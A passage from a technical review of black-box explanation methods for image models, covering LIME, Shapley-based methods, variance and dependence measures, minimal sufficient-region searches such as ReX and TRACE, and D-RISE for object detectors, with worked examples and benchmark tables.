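They attribute the instability to the weights. In their account, a masked image with h hidden superpixels gets a weight of exp(−h/σ²), with σ = 0.25 by default. For an image with 20 superpixels, hiding half of them gives a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and hiding just one gives 10⁻⁷. Nearly all the masked images then have almost no effect on the fit, and the regression's penalty on large coefficients pushes every coefficient towards zero. Garreau and Mardaoui give a different formula for the default, under which a mask that hides half of the superpixels has a weight of 0.50. If the software uses that formula, vanishing weights can't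 explain the instability. Ordinary sampling noise is then a more likely cause, since the regression estimates about 100 coefficients from 1,000 masks.

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to draw masks in proportion to their weights instead of weighting them after sampling, which converges to the same result but wastes fewer queries. Each superpixel stays visible with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). At σ = 1 this is 73%, which seems reasonable. At σ = 0.25 the method would hide a given superpixel only about once in nine million draws, so the kernel width σ has to change as well.

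LIME looks more consistent in other measurements. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran it ten times on each of 100 images and compared the rankings of the ten most important superpixels. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.889, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.88 between pairs of runs. But the comparison left out the weaker superpixels, whose ranks are most likely to change.

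Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) found in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* that agreement on scanned documents depended heavily on the segmentation. They explained a ResNet-50 that sorts pages into 16 types, testing it on invoices, budgets and forms. They divided the pages into superpixels, regular grids, and the boxes that a text-recognition program draws around text.

| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | Variance the linear model fits | Insertion area | Deletion area |
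|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to regions that match the structure of the page, and the text boxes do have the best insertion and deletion areas. But the 4 × 4 grid is the most stable option even though it ignores the text, and stability falls steadily as the grid becomes finer. The number of regions probably explains most of the differences in stability, because more regions mean more coefficients to estimate from the same number of masks.

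LIME's two areas with Quickshift, 0.080 and 0.073, are also nearly equal. If both curves use the same fill, reversing a ranking swaps its two areas, so LIME's ranking would be barely better than the same ranking reversed.

Using text boxes instead of superpixels as LIME's regions also exposed a flaw in the classifier, which had learned to use identification codes on the page images as a shortcut. Explanations based on superpixels often did not show this.

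### Shapley values

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses this rule to explain predictions, under the name SHAP. For images, the regions are the team and the score is the winnings.

Suppose we add the regions to an empty image one at a time, in random order. A region's Shapley value is the average amount by which the score rises when that region appears. For n regions,

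φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (g(S with i) − g(S)),

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain region i, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

Wheel A raises the score by 9 in the half of the orders where it comes before B, and by 1 in the half where it comes after. Its Shapley value is therefore 5, B's is also 5, and the sky's is 0.

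Shapley values are the only way of dividing the score that satisfies four axioms, which *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) lists:

- Efficiency: the values add up to g(D) − g(∅), the difference between the full score and the empty score. Here that is 10.
- Symmetry: two regions that always add the same amount get the same value.
- Null player: a region that never changes the score gets zero.
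- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, its values are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula using a property called consistency, which means that if the model changes so that a region adds at least as much as before, whichever other regions are visible, the region's value must not fall. They argue that if a method gives each region a fixed amount of credit but doesn't produce Shapley values, it violates either consistency or the requirement that the amounts add up to the score.

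Shapley's formula and the unweighted linear fit both give 5, 5, 0 in the wheel example, but only because just two regions matter. Suppose a photograph contains ten goldfish, each in its own region, and the score is 1 if any of them is visible. Each fish has a Shapley value of 0.1 but gets only 1/512, or about 0.002, in an unweighted fit, because random masks rarely hide all the other fish, which was also the difficulty with RISE.

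The axioms settle how to divide credit, but a single number per region may not be what we want. Suppose a neuron like Tanaka's pear-shape cell scores 10 when the head and body are both visible and 0 otherwise. Each part adds 10 if it is added second and nothing if it is added first, so the Shapley values are again 5 and 5. Two parts that can replace each other therefore get almost the same explanation as two parts that only work together.

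### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP computes Shapley values with LIME's machinery. Lundberg and Lee prove that a weighted linear fit recovers them exactly if it uses every mask, has no penalty on large coefficients, and gives a mask that keeps k of n regions the weight

(n − 1) / [(n choose k) × k × (n − k)].

The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, so the fitted model must match the score exactly for the empty image and the full image. In the wheel example, that fixes the intercept at 0 and makes the three coefficients add up to 10. The other six masks each have a weight of 1/3. By symmetry, A and B get the same coefficient x, so the sky gets 10 − 2x. The squared error is smallest at x = 5.

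Matching the two ends moves the error to the middle, as the predictions with the sky visible show.

| Wheels visible | True score | Equal weights | LIME's default weights | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 5.0 | 0 |
| One | 9 | 7 | 7.8 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 12 | 10.6 | 10 |

KernelSHAP and LIME emphasise very different masks. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as a linear fit to masks drawn with probabilities proportional to their weights. On a 7 by 7 grid, about 23% of those masks would keep exactly one region or hide exactly one, which almost never happens when each region is kept with probability one-half.

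Lundberg and Lee also define g slightly differently from what is usual for images. In theory, their score for a partly hidden image is the model's average output over all images that share the visible part. This average is hard to compute, so in practice researchers replace the missing regions with an average over other images or a single fill, and the Shapley values depend on that choice.

### The cost of sampling

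Computing exact Shapley values for n regions requires the score of every set of regions, which takes 2ⁿ queries. That is feasible for ten regions (1,024 queries) but not for the 49 cells of a 7 by 7 grid. The simplest approximation is to add the regions in random orders and average the rise in score from each region. Each order on that grid takes 48 queries between the empty and the full image, so 100 orders take about 4,800. Adding wheel A raises the score by either 9 or 1, so the average rise over 100 orders is typically off by 0.4, and reducing the error to 0.04 takes 10,000 orders.

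Regression usually needs fewer queries, because each masked image helps determine every coefficient. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two approaches on decision trees, including one that used only 3 of 100 inputs, and found regression much more accurate for the same number of samples.

An even simpler improvement is to pair every mask with its negative, as with RISE. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that this pairing reduces KernelSHAP's error, and reports very accurate average estimates from 256 samples in one example. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why it works. Any score can be split into two parts:

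odd part of S = [g(S) − g(everything except S)] / 2

even part of S = [g(S) + g(everything except S)] / 2

The Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairing removes the even part from the regression. For the wheels, the odd part is −5 with no wheels, 0 with one and 5 with both. This is exactly linear, so paired KernelSHAP gives 5, 5 and 0 with no sampling error once it has enough different masks to determine the coefficients. The linear model's misfit is entirely in the even part.

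Fumagalli and colleagues build on this with OddSHAP, which fits the odd part with products of regions as well as single regions. It first uses a stand-in model that takes little compute to find the products worth including. OddSHAP was the most accurate method in their benchmark when many queries were available, so it may help less with few queries.

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, 2026) reduces the computation needed for images by dividing credit through a tree of regions. The tree splits the image into large regions that follow its colours and shapes, then splits those into smaller ones, so the method can concentrate its queries on the branches that matter. The results depend on the tree as well as the score, so they aren't generally the same as ordinary Shapley values for the smallest regions.

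Small problems need much less sampling. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies robot controllers instead of image regions, compared sampled Shapley values with exact ones in artificial tests small enough to compute exactly. With 128 random orders, the rank correlation between the two stayed above 0.89.

### Shares of the variance

Engineers and physicists use Sobol indices to find which inputs to a system cause most of the variation in its output. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) applies them to images by masking regions at random and dividing the variance in the model's score among the regions.

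Each region gets two numbers. The first-order index is the share of the variance that the region explains alone, and the total index also includes its interactions with other regions:

first-order index of A = Var(mean score given A) / Var(score)

total index of A = mean of Var(score when only A varies) / Var(score).

The scores of the eight wheel masks have a mean of 7 and a variance of 16.5. The mean is 9.5 when A is visible and 4.5 when it is hidden, each 2.5 from the overall mean, so A's first-order index is 2.5²/16.5 = 0.38. For the total index, when B is visible, hiding A lowers the score from 10 to 9, and these two scores have a variance of 0.25. When B is hidden, hiding A lowers the score from 9 to 0, which gives a variance of 20.25. The average of the two variances is 10.25, so A's total index is 10.25/16.5 = 0.62.

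The gap of 0.24 between the two indices is the share of the variance that comes from A and B interacting. It equals the share that the unweighted linear model failed to fit.

To estimate the indices, Fel and colleagues draw two sets of N masks from a sequence that covers the possibilities more evenly than random numbers. The values in a mask range from 0 to 1, so regions can be partly dimmed. For each of the d regions, they copy the first set and replace only that region's values with those from the second set. They compare the scores before and after the replacement to measure how much that region matters. The procedure takes N(d + 2) queries, or 3,936 with N = 32 and an 11 by 11 grid, about half of RISE's 8,000.

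Using half as many queries as RISE, the method beat it in the pointing game on both networks and both photo collections, for example by 89.6% to 86.4% with ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC. It also had a lower deletion area on all four networks tested, including 0.121 against 0.127 on ResNet50V2. With 492 queries, its deletion area rose to 0.151, worse than RISE's.

Fel and colleagues also compared short runs of each method with a run of 10,000 queries. After 1,000 queries, the rank correlation with the long run was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE, and after 7,000 it was 0.97 and 0.73. These figures measure each method's consistency, not its accuracy. They may also overstate Sobol's consistency, because evenly spaced sequences normally begin with the same points, so its short and long runs could have shared many masks.

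Variance has no sign, so a region that suppresses the score gets a high index just like one that supports it. Fel and colleagues therefore tried giving each index a plus or minus sign, depending on whether hiding that region alone lowered or raised the score. This improved VGG-16's results in the pointing game, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object, but worsened deletion results on all four networks. The sign can be unreliable for redundant regions, because hiding just one of them barely changes the score.

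### Dependence between a region and the score

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which is zero when the score is statistically independent of whether a region is visible, and larger when the two are more closely related.

The general formula is abstract, but with masks that keep each region with probability one-half it reduces to a comparison of pairs. Take two random masks and measure how similar their scores are, from near 0 for very different scores to 1 for equal ones. Then

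The HSIC of region i is ¼ × (mean similarity when both masks treat i the same way − mean similarity when they treat it differently).

If region i doesn't matter, the two masks' scores are equally similar on average whether or not the masks agree about i. With the median score of 9 as the width of the similarity measure, the mean similarity is 0.90 when the masks agree about wheel A and 0.78 when they don't. For the sky, it is 0.84 in both cases.

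HSIC can detect effects that a difference between averages would miss, such as a region that makes the score more variable without raising or lowering its mean. It also needs fewer queries than Sobol, because every region's value comes from the same set of masks. Novello and colleagues used 764 masks in a fast version and 1,536 in a more accurate one, both on a 7 by 7 grid. They compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with these results for ResNet-50:

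| Method | Deletion area | Insertion area | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.186 | 0.472 | 6.5 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.185 | 0.480 | 4.1 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.4 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.3 |
| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 | 0.470 | 1.0 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.7 |

HSIC had the lowest deletion area of these methods on all four networks and took about a fifth of Sobol's time. RISE had the best insertion area on all four, by a clear margin. Novello and colleagues suggest that spread-out maps like RISE's score better on insertion, while sharper maps like HSIC's score better on deletion. If so, neither result shows which map is closer to what the network used. The scores also depend on the set-up. LIME's deletion area on ResNet-50 was 0.186 here but 0.122, which is far better, in Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison. RISE's was nearly the same in both.

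### Interactions between regions

An interaction measure can separate the redundant wheels from the two halves of the pear, which Shapley values can't. For two regions A and B, compare what they add together with what they add separately:

interaction = g(A and B) − g(A) − g(B) + g(∅).

For the wheels, this is 10 − 9 − 9 + 0 = −8, which is negative because either wheel can replace the other. For the head and body of the pear, it is 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +10, because each needs the other. With more regions, the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average this quantity over different choices of which other regions are visible. The Banzhaf index weights all these choices equally.

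HSIC can also measure interactions, by subtracting the separate values of two regions from their joint value. For a photograph of a puma, Novello and colleagues found an interaction of 9.2 between the left and right whiskers, more than the 8.2 for the most important single region, the area around the eye and forehead. But HSIC has no sign either, so we can't tell whether the network needs both sets of whiskers or whether one is enough. They also chose their example images for strong interactions. A 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells, and the largest of so many noisy estimates is likely to be too high.

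Recent work on interactions focuses on models that combine images and text. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) measures interactions between image patches and words in CLIP. In one photograph, a patch showing part of a word on a sign interacted strongly with another patch of the same word and with "town" in the caption. *MultiSHAP* (2025) produces similar maps using Shapley interactions, and reports a case where the model's confidence came from background words combined with unrelated patches.

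These maps need many queries because there are so many pairs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) explains CLIP on 200 image-caption pairs, each with about 60 to 72 patches and words. Sixty items form 1,770 pairs, so a regression with a constant term and a coefficient for every item and pair has 1,831 unknowns, more than 1,000 queries can determine without further assumptions. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, improved on the original regression when given 1,000 to 100,000 queries.

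CoPAIR, the method in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), avoids measuring every pair of superpixels by starting with coarser regions. It groups 64 superpixels by position and scores each group with everything else hidden. It then keeps the highest-scoring groups, tests all pairs of those, and starts a full ranking from the best candidate. With eight groups, testing every group and every pair would take 36 queries, whereas 64 superpixels form 2,016 pairs. Gu and colleagues note that a coarse group can mix parts of an object with background, so the result isn't the smallest possible explanation. The shortlist can also miss regions like the head and body of the pear, which score zero alone and could drop out before the method tests them together.

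## How can one find the smallest region that preserves or destroys a prediction?

A saliency map assigns every region a number, but the reader must choose the cutoff for importance. In the wheel example, the Shapley values are 5, 5 and 0, so any sensible cutoff keeps both wheels, although one wheel alone scores 9 out of 10. Other methods look for either the smallest set of regions that preserves the prediction or the smallest set whose removal destroys it. A single query with only those regions visible can check whether a set preserves the prediction.

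### Simplifying a scene until the label changes

Zhou and colleagues did this in 2014. They took scenes that Places-CNN classified correctly, divided each one into segments, and repeated a single step: try removing each remaining segment, then discard the one whose loss lowers the correct category's score least. They stopped when the network chose a different category. (They edited the photographs in "gradient space", a computer graphics technique based on differences between neighbouring pixels. It doesn't use the network's gradients.)

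One version used segments drawn by a program. Another used photographs in which people had outlined the objects, which made it possible to tally which objects remained.

| Scene | Objects left in the simplified image |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

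The network evidently relies on beds to recognise bedrooms. The lower figures are harder to interpret, because a window can only remain if the photograph has one, and the procedure may remove an object just because something else was enough for the prediction. In the wheel example, it removes the sky first and then one of the wheels, which lowers the score by only 1 point. The simplified image keeps the other wheel, although both were equally good evidence.

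Starting from n segments, the procedure can take n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 runs. That is 210 runs for 20 segments and 2,080 for 64.

### Sufficient regions and destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, define two goals:

- The smallest sufficient region is the smallest region that allows a confident classification on its own.
- The smallest destroying region is the smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification.

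For a photograph of several seals, the sufficient region was tiny and showed parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers. The network was still more than 90% confident, though Dabkowski and Gal say that even a person would find the animal hard to recognise. The destroying region was much larger because it had to remove the evidence for every seal.

If revealing more of the image never turns a correct answer into a wrong one, hiding a region destroys the prediction exactly when that region overlaps every region sufficient to preserve it. Otherwise, some sufficient region would remain fully visible. Either wheel is sufficient, so the smallest destroying region contains both. Tanaka's pear-shape cell needs the head and the body together, so hiding either part destroys its response.

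### Finding the mask by gradient descent

If a mask M can take any value from 0 to 1 at each pixel, finding either region becomes an optimisation problem. Dabkowski and Gal minimise

λ₁ × roughness of M + λ₂ × mean of M − log p(only M visible) + λ₃ × p(M hidden)^λ₄,

where p is the probability of the class and the λs are fixed settings. The first two terms favour smooth, small masks. The third rewards a region that is sufficient, and the fourth penalises any class probability that remains when the region is hidden.

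Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi developed a similar method in the same year. According to Dabkowski and Gal, it leaves out the sufficiency term and improves each mask by gradient descent, which normally takes more than 100 steps per image.

The roughness penalty prevents masks that destroy the prediction without hiding anything. Dabkowski and Gal show one that changes a photograph of a tabby cat so slightly that people can hardly see it, yet the network no longer recognises the cat. A search over a few dozen whole regions is much less likely to find such a mask.

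Both methods use gradient descent, so they need access to the classifier's gradients. Dabkowski and Gal describe the classifier in both methods as a black box, but they also write that their method applies to any "differentiable" classifier.

Dabkowski and Gal's main contribution is a second network that draws the mask directly. They train it on 250,000 images using the classifier's gradients, and afterwards it produces more than 100 masks per second without access to the classifier. On ImageNet, a box around its mask failed to match the object 36.9% of the time, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre of the image. But the network only predicts which region matters, without testing that region on the photograph in question, and they acknowledge that it may have biases of its own.

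*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) compared many versions of this approach. The masks located objects best when training tested both the visible region alone and the image without it. Training the classifier alongside the masking network also helped, but the resulting masks show regions that any classifier might use. Phang and colleagues warn that these masks may be a poor guide to what one particular classifier relies on.

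### ReX splits the image into four

ReX (Causal Responsibility eXplanations) needs only the label that the model returns. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a set of pixels that meets two conditions:

1. When a fill replaces every other pixel, the model gives the same label as for the whole image.
2. No smaller set within it does the same.

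*You Only Explain Once* (2023) calls a visible area that meets the first condition a cause of the classification. The second condition makes the area minimal, but not necessarily the smallest, because a smaller explanation may exist elsewhere in the image.

A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does. The same definition applies to whole regions. If a score of 9 is enough to keep the label, each wheel has a responsibility of 1, while the head and body of the pear have 1/2 each, a difference that Shapley values could not show.

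The pseudocode in Chockler and colleagues' paper uses a different formula, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other regions to hide before this one becomes necessary. That formula would give each wheel 1/2 and each half of the pear 1, the reverse of what the definition gives. The paper's worked example follows the definition.

Finding exact explanations would mean testing an enormous number of pixel sets, so ReX approximates them:

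1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles, and query the model on all 14 ways of keeping one, two or three of them.
2. Calculate each rectangle's responsibility from the combinations that keep the label.
3. Take the smallest combination that keeps the label and split its rectangles into four again. If the label needs two rectangles together, leave one intact while splitting the other, then swap.
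4. Stop when the rectangles contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
5. Repeat from 20 random starting partitions, average the results, and rank the pixels.
6. Add pixels to an empty image in that order until the original label returns.

The final set is always sufficient, because the model itself has given it the right label. It may still contain some unnecessary pixels.

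Seven rounds of splitting reduce a 224 by 224 image to pieces of about 3 pixels each. If one rectangle is enough in every round, each starting partition takes about 98 queries (7 rounds of 14), and 20 partitions take about 2,000. For a region that covers 3% of the image, the last step can add 1,500 more if ReX queries the model after every pixel, as in the pseudocode.

ReX could also explain a neuron if the label test were replaced by a rule such as "the activation stays above 80% of its original value". Unlike with RISE, each neuron would need a separate search, because ReX uses the results for that neuron to decide where to split next.

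Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods by applying step 6 to each method's ranking. On ImageNet photographs, the resulting regions covered these shares of the image:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |
| Grad-CAM (uses gradients) | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |

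ReX found the smallest regions on all three networks. Chockler and colleagues report that its explanations average 3% to 5% of the image, but that holds only for the two convolutional networks. On the transformer, LIME also had a larger insertion area than ReX (0.726 against 0.687).

They ran every method with its default settings, which may be why KernelSHAP did so badly. In Novello and colleagues' comparison, KernelSHAP did about as well as LIME.

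They also divided each insertion area by the network's confidence in the full image. For ReX on ResNet-50, the average was 1.11. A value above 1 means the network was often more confident when it saw only part of the image, so revealing more can lower its confidence. The rule that connects sufficient and destroying regions is therefore only approximate for real networks.

### One photograph can have several sufficient regions

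ReX found a real case of the two-wheel example in a photograph of a bus whose middle was hidden behind a person. ResNet-50 could recognise the bus from the rear tyre alone. ReX also found a second explanation around the front tyre, which needed a small piece of the rear tyre as well.

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) introduces MULTEX, which searches the responsibility map with a "spotlight" so that its explanations come from different parts of the image. In a photograph of a starfish, the map had four separate peaks, and each led to a different region that was enough for the label "starfish".

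Someone who saw only one of the starfish regions might wrongly expect the label to change if they covered it.

The extra regions keep the deletion curve high. The starfish had an excellent insertion area of 0.97, but its deletion area was 0.32, compared with 0.10 for a bison with only one peak. Chockler and colleagues conclude that deletion is not a robust measure of an explanation's quality. Their example shows that deletion areas for different photographs aren't comparable. It is a weaker objection to comparing two rankings for the same photograph, because a ranking that puts all four starfish regions first should get a lower deletion area than one that finds only one of them early.

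Like other masking methods, ReX tests regions on an artificial background. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which also uses ReX, acknowledges that almost every altered image it creates is unlike the training data. A patch that keeps the label on a blank background may therefore not be what the network relied on in the full photograph. If the network gives the blank background the same label as the photograph, the definition allows an empty explanation.

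### Adding one region at a time

Whereas Zhou and colleagues started with the full image and removed segments, *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts with nothing and adds regions. It divides the image into a grid, ranks the patches with an existing saliency map, and groups patches of similar rank into regions. A greedy search then repeatedly adds the region that most increases an objective F.

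F is the sum of four scores, with equal weights by default:

- Confidence measures how certain the prediction is when only the chosen regions are visible. It comes from a network trained to estimate its own uncertainty.
- Effectiveness adds up each region's distance from the most similar other region, which discourages near-duplicates.
- Consistency measures how closely the visible regions' internal features match the target's features. It is a form of sufficiency.
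- Collaboration measures how poorly the rest of the image matches those features. It is a form of necessity.

Because the method reads internal features, it needs forward access as well as the extra network for uncertainty.

Chen and colleagues support the greedy search with a theorem about submodular functions. F is submodular if adding a region helps less when more regions are already present:

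F(S with r) − F(S) ≥ F(T with r) − F(T), whenever T contains all of S.

If F is submodular and adding regions never lowers it, a greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value possible with the same number of regions. Wheel B adds 9 points to an empty image but only 1 point when wheel A is already there, so the wheels satisfy submodularity. The pear's body adds nothing to an empty image but 10 points once the head is visible, which violates it.

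To prove that their F is submodular, Chen and colleagues assume that each added region contributes to the interpretation, which is a strong assumption about a neural network. They justify the collaboration score by noting that some regions have little effect alone but are indispensable in a group. An ordinary sufficiency score that behaves this way cannot be submodular.

They tested the method on two face datasets and one bird dataset. For correct predictions, it improved on HSIC's deletion scores by 8.4%, 1.0% and 5.3%, and on its insertion scores by 1.1%, 0.2% and 6.1%. The gains were larger on misclassified birds, where the average highest confidence rose by 81.0% and the insertion score by 18.4%.

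### Where greedy search goes wrong

Suppose an image has three regions, D, E and F. The score is 10 if D and E are both visible. If they aren't, the score is 3 when F is visible and 0 when it is hidden. We want to find the two regions that give the highest score.

D and E each score 0 alone and F scores 3, so a greedy search takes F first. Adding either D or E leaves the score at 3. The best pair, D and E, scores 10, so the search reaches only 30% of the best value. The 63% guarantee doesn't apply because the score isn't submodular. E adds nothing when only F is visible, but adds 7 points when D and F are both visible.

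Removing regions one at a time works here. Hiding F doesn't lower the score, so we remove it first and keep D and E. But if we want just one region, this fails too, because removing D or E next lowers the score to 0, while F alone would have scored 3.

Another remedy is to score each region by the average of its sufficiency and necessity. Hiding D lowers the prediction score from 10 to 3, so D scores (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5. F scores (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, so the search starts with D (or E, which ties with it). For the second region, D and E together score (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5, and D and F score (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5. The search now finds the right pair, but each candidate takes two queries instead of one.

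### Cheaper searches

According to Gu and colleagues, Visual Precision Search (2025) extended this kind of search to object detectors. PhaseWin (2026) reduced the computation by no longer rescoring every remaining region after each choice, so the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of regions.

A full greedy ranking of 64 superpixels scores 2,080 candidate sets. Gu and colleagues report about 4,100 queries, roughly double that number, as we would expect if the search tests each candidate for both sufficiency and necessity. On photographs that ResNet-101 classified correctly, PhaseWin needed only 1,750 queries and had an insertion area of 0.804, compared with 0.841 for greedy search. With CLIP RN101, a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, the difference was larger: 0.569 for PhaseWin and 0.668 for greedy search. Gu and colleagues attribute most of the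 gap to images where superpixel boundaries split important evidence.

Their first answer to this problem is CoPAIR, which tests pairs of coarse regions before the main search begins. By default, it combines 64 superpixels into 16 groups, drops the two lowest-scoring groups, and tests all 91 pairs of the remaining 14. It would probably find D and E because it drops so few groups.

### TRACE samples whole sets

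TRACE, their second method, fixes the number of regions in advance and searches for the best set of that size. For image classification it chooses 8 of 64 superpixels, which allows about 4.4 billion sets. It works as follows:

1. Give every region a preference of 0.
2. Add random noise to the preferences and select the 8 regions with the highest totals. Do this 32 times to get 32 sets.
3. Query the model on each set, with everything else hidden.
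4. Take the 7 sets with the highest scores, and calculate the share of them that contain each region.
5. Raise the preferences of regions that appear often in those sets, and lower the others.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been five rounds, then return the best set seen in any of them.

In step 5, if a region appears in a share s of the best sets, TRACE calculates

p = 0.95s + 0.05 × 8/64

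new preference = 0.3 × old preference + 0.7 × log(p / (1 − p)).

After the first round, a region that appears in 5 of the 7 best sets has a preference of 0.54, and a region that appears in none of them has a preference of −3.55. The first region is then about 60 times as likely as the second to be the top choice in the next set. Seven sets are little evidence for such a large change, because a region with no effect on its own is absent from all seven about 40% of the time.

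TRACE can find combinations that a greedy search misses. Suppose D, E and F are the only regions that matter among the 64. A random set of 8 contains both D and E with probability 8/64 × 7/63 = 1/72, so the first 32 sets have a 36% chance of including the pair. If the preferences never changed, the chance over all 160 sets would be 89%. For three regions that only have an effect together, it would be 19%. Updating the preferences helps once a good combination has been sampled, but before that it may favour F and push D or E out of the sets.

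Gu and colleagues give a similar calculation for the general case. If 1% of all sets score at least 80% as high as the best one, 160 random sets have an 80% chance of including such a set. If each update also multiplies the odds of drawing one by 1.5, a factor they assume rather than measure, the chance rises to 98.5%.

TRACE can return its set of 8 regions directly, after at most 160 queries. To get a full ranking, it orders those regions greedily, keeps the first few that together reach 80% of the set's score, and ranks all the other regions with a greedy search.

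### Results on ImageNet

Gu and colleagues tested these searches on CLIP ViT-L/14, a version of CLIP with a vision transformer. On ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly, greedy search had an insertion area of 0.843, and starting from TRACE's set raised this to 0.868. A smaller test on 100 such photographs compared different starting sets, with these average query counts:

| Starting set for greedy search | Insertion area | Deletion area | Queries |
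|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.839 | 0.108 | 4,112 |
| Random (three runs) | 0.825–0.827 | 0.129–0.143 | 3,691–3,742 |
| CoPAIR | 0.865 | 0.125 | 3,653 |
| TRACE | 0.872 | 0.120 | 3,733 |

TRACE improved insertion while using 9% fewer queries. Random starting sets saved about as many queries but made insertion worse, so the improvement comes from TRACE's choice of regions.

Deletion became slightly worse with TRACE, probably because TRACE selects sets only for sufficiency. The effect was larger on CLIP RN101, where TRACE raised the deletion area from 0.046 to 0.072. CoPAIR also had a better insertion area on that network, at 0.704 compared with 0.685 for TRACE.

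All these searches did much better than RISE, whose insertion area on ResNet-101 was 0.622. The comparison favors greedy search, though, because it chooses regions by nearly the same quantity that the insertion curve measures. Gu and colleagues also applied TRACE to multimodal models, where a small set of regions can be enough to correct a wrong answer.

The regions TRACE picks depend heavily on how many the user asks for. When Gu and colleagues ran it separately for 4 and for 8 regions, the top four of the larger set shared only 43% of their regions with the smaller set. The insertion areas were nearly the same, 0.868 and 0.872, so many photographs may have several good sets, as the starfish did.

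## How are detectors, multimodal models and closed services explained from their outputs?

RISE, LIME and the region searches all need one number for each altered image. A classifier provides it directly, as a class probability. An object detector returns a list of boxes, a multimodal model returns text, and a commercial service may return only a label. The researcher must first choose how to turn such an output into a score, and this choice determines what the map explains.

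### Scoring a detected box

A detector proposes many boxes, each with a probability for every class. Some detectors also give each box an objectness score, the probability that it contains any object. Hiding part of the image can move a box, change its class or make it disappear, so a method that masks the image has no fixed output to compare from one mask to the next.

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solve this problem with D-RISE, an extension of RISE. The user chooses a target, which is a box with a class label. After each masked run, D-RISE compares the target with every box the detector proposes:

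similarity = IoU of the two boxes × cosine similarity of their class probabilities × objectness of the proposed box.

D-RISE scores each masked image by the highest similarity that any proposed box reaches. If the detector doesn't produce an objectness score, D-RISE leaves that factor out of the similarity.

Suppose the target is a dog. One proposed box has an IoU of 0.8 with the target, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.7, so its overall similarity is the product, 0.50. Another box fits the dog's outline better, with an IoU of 0.95 and an objectness of 0.9, but its most probable class is "sofa" and its class similarity is only 0.3, so its overall similarity is 0.26. The masked image's score is the higher of the two, 0.50. Because the factors are multiplied, a box needs both the right location and the right class to score well.

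The remaining steps are the same as in RISE. For most of their maps, Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks on a 16 by 16 grid, which took about 70 seconds per image with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. The same set of runs can explain every box in the image, because only the comparison with the target changes from box to box.

They compared D-RISE with two gradient-based methods on YOLOv3's detections in the MS-COCO photographs:

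| Method | Highest point inside the box | Highest point on the object | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.0% | 52.0% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

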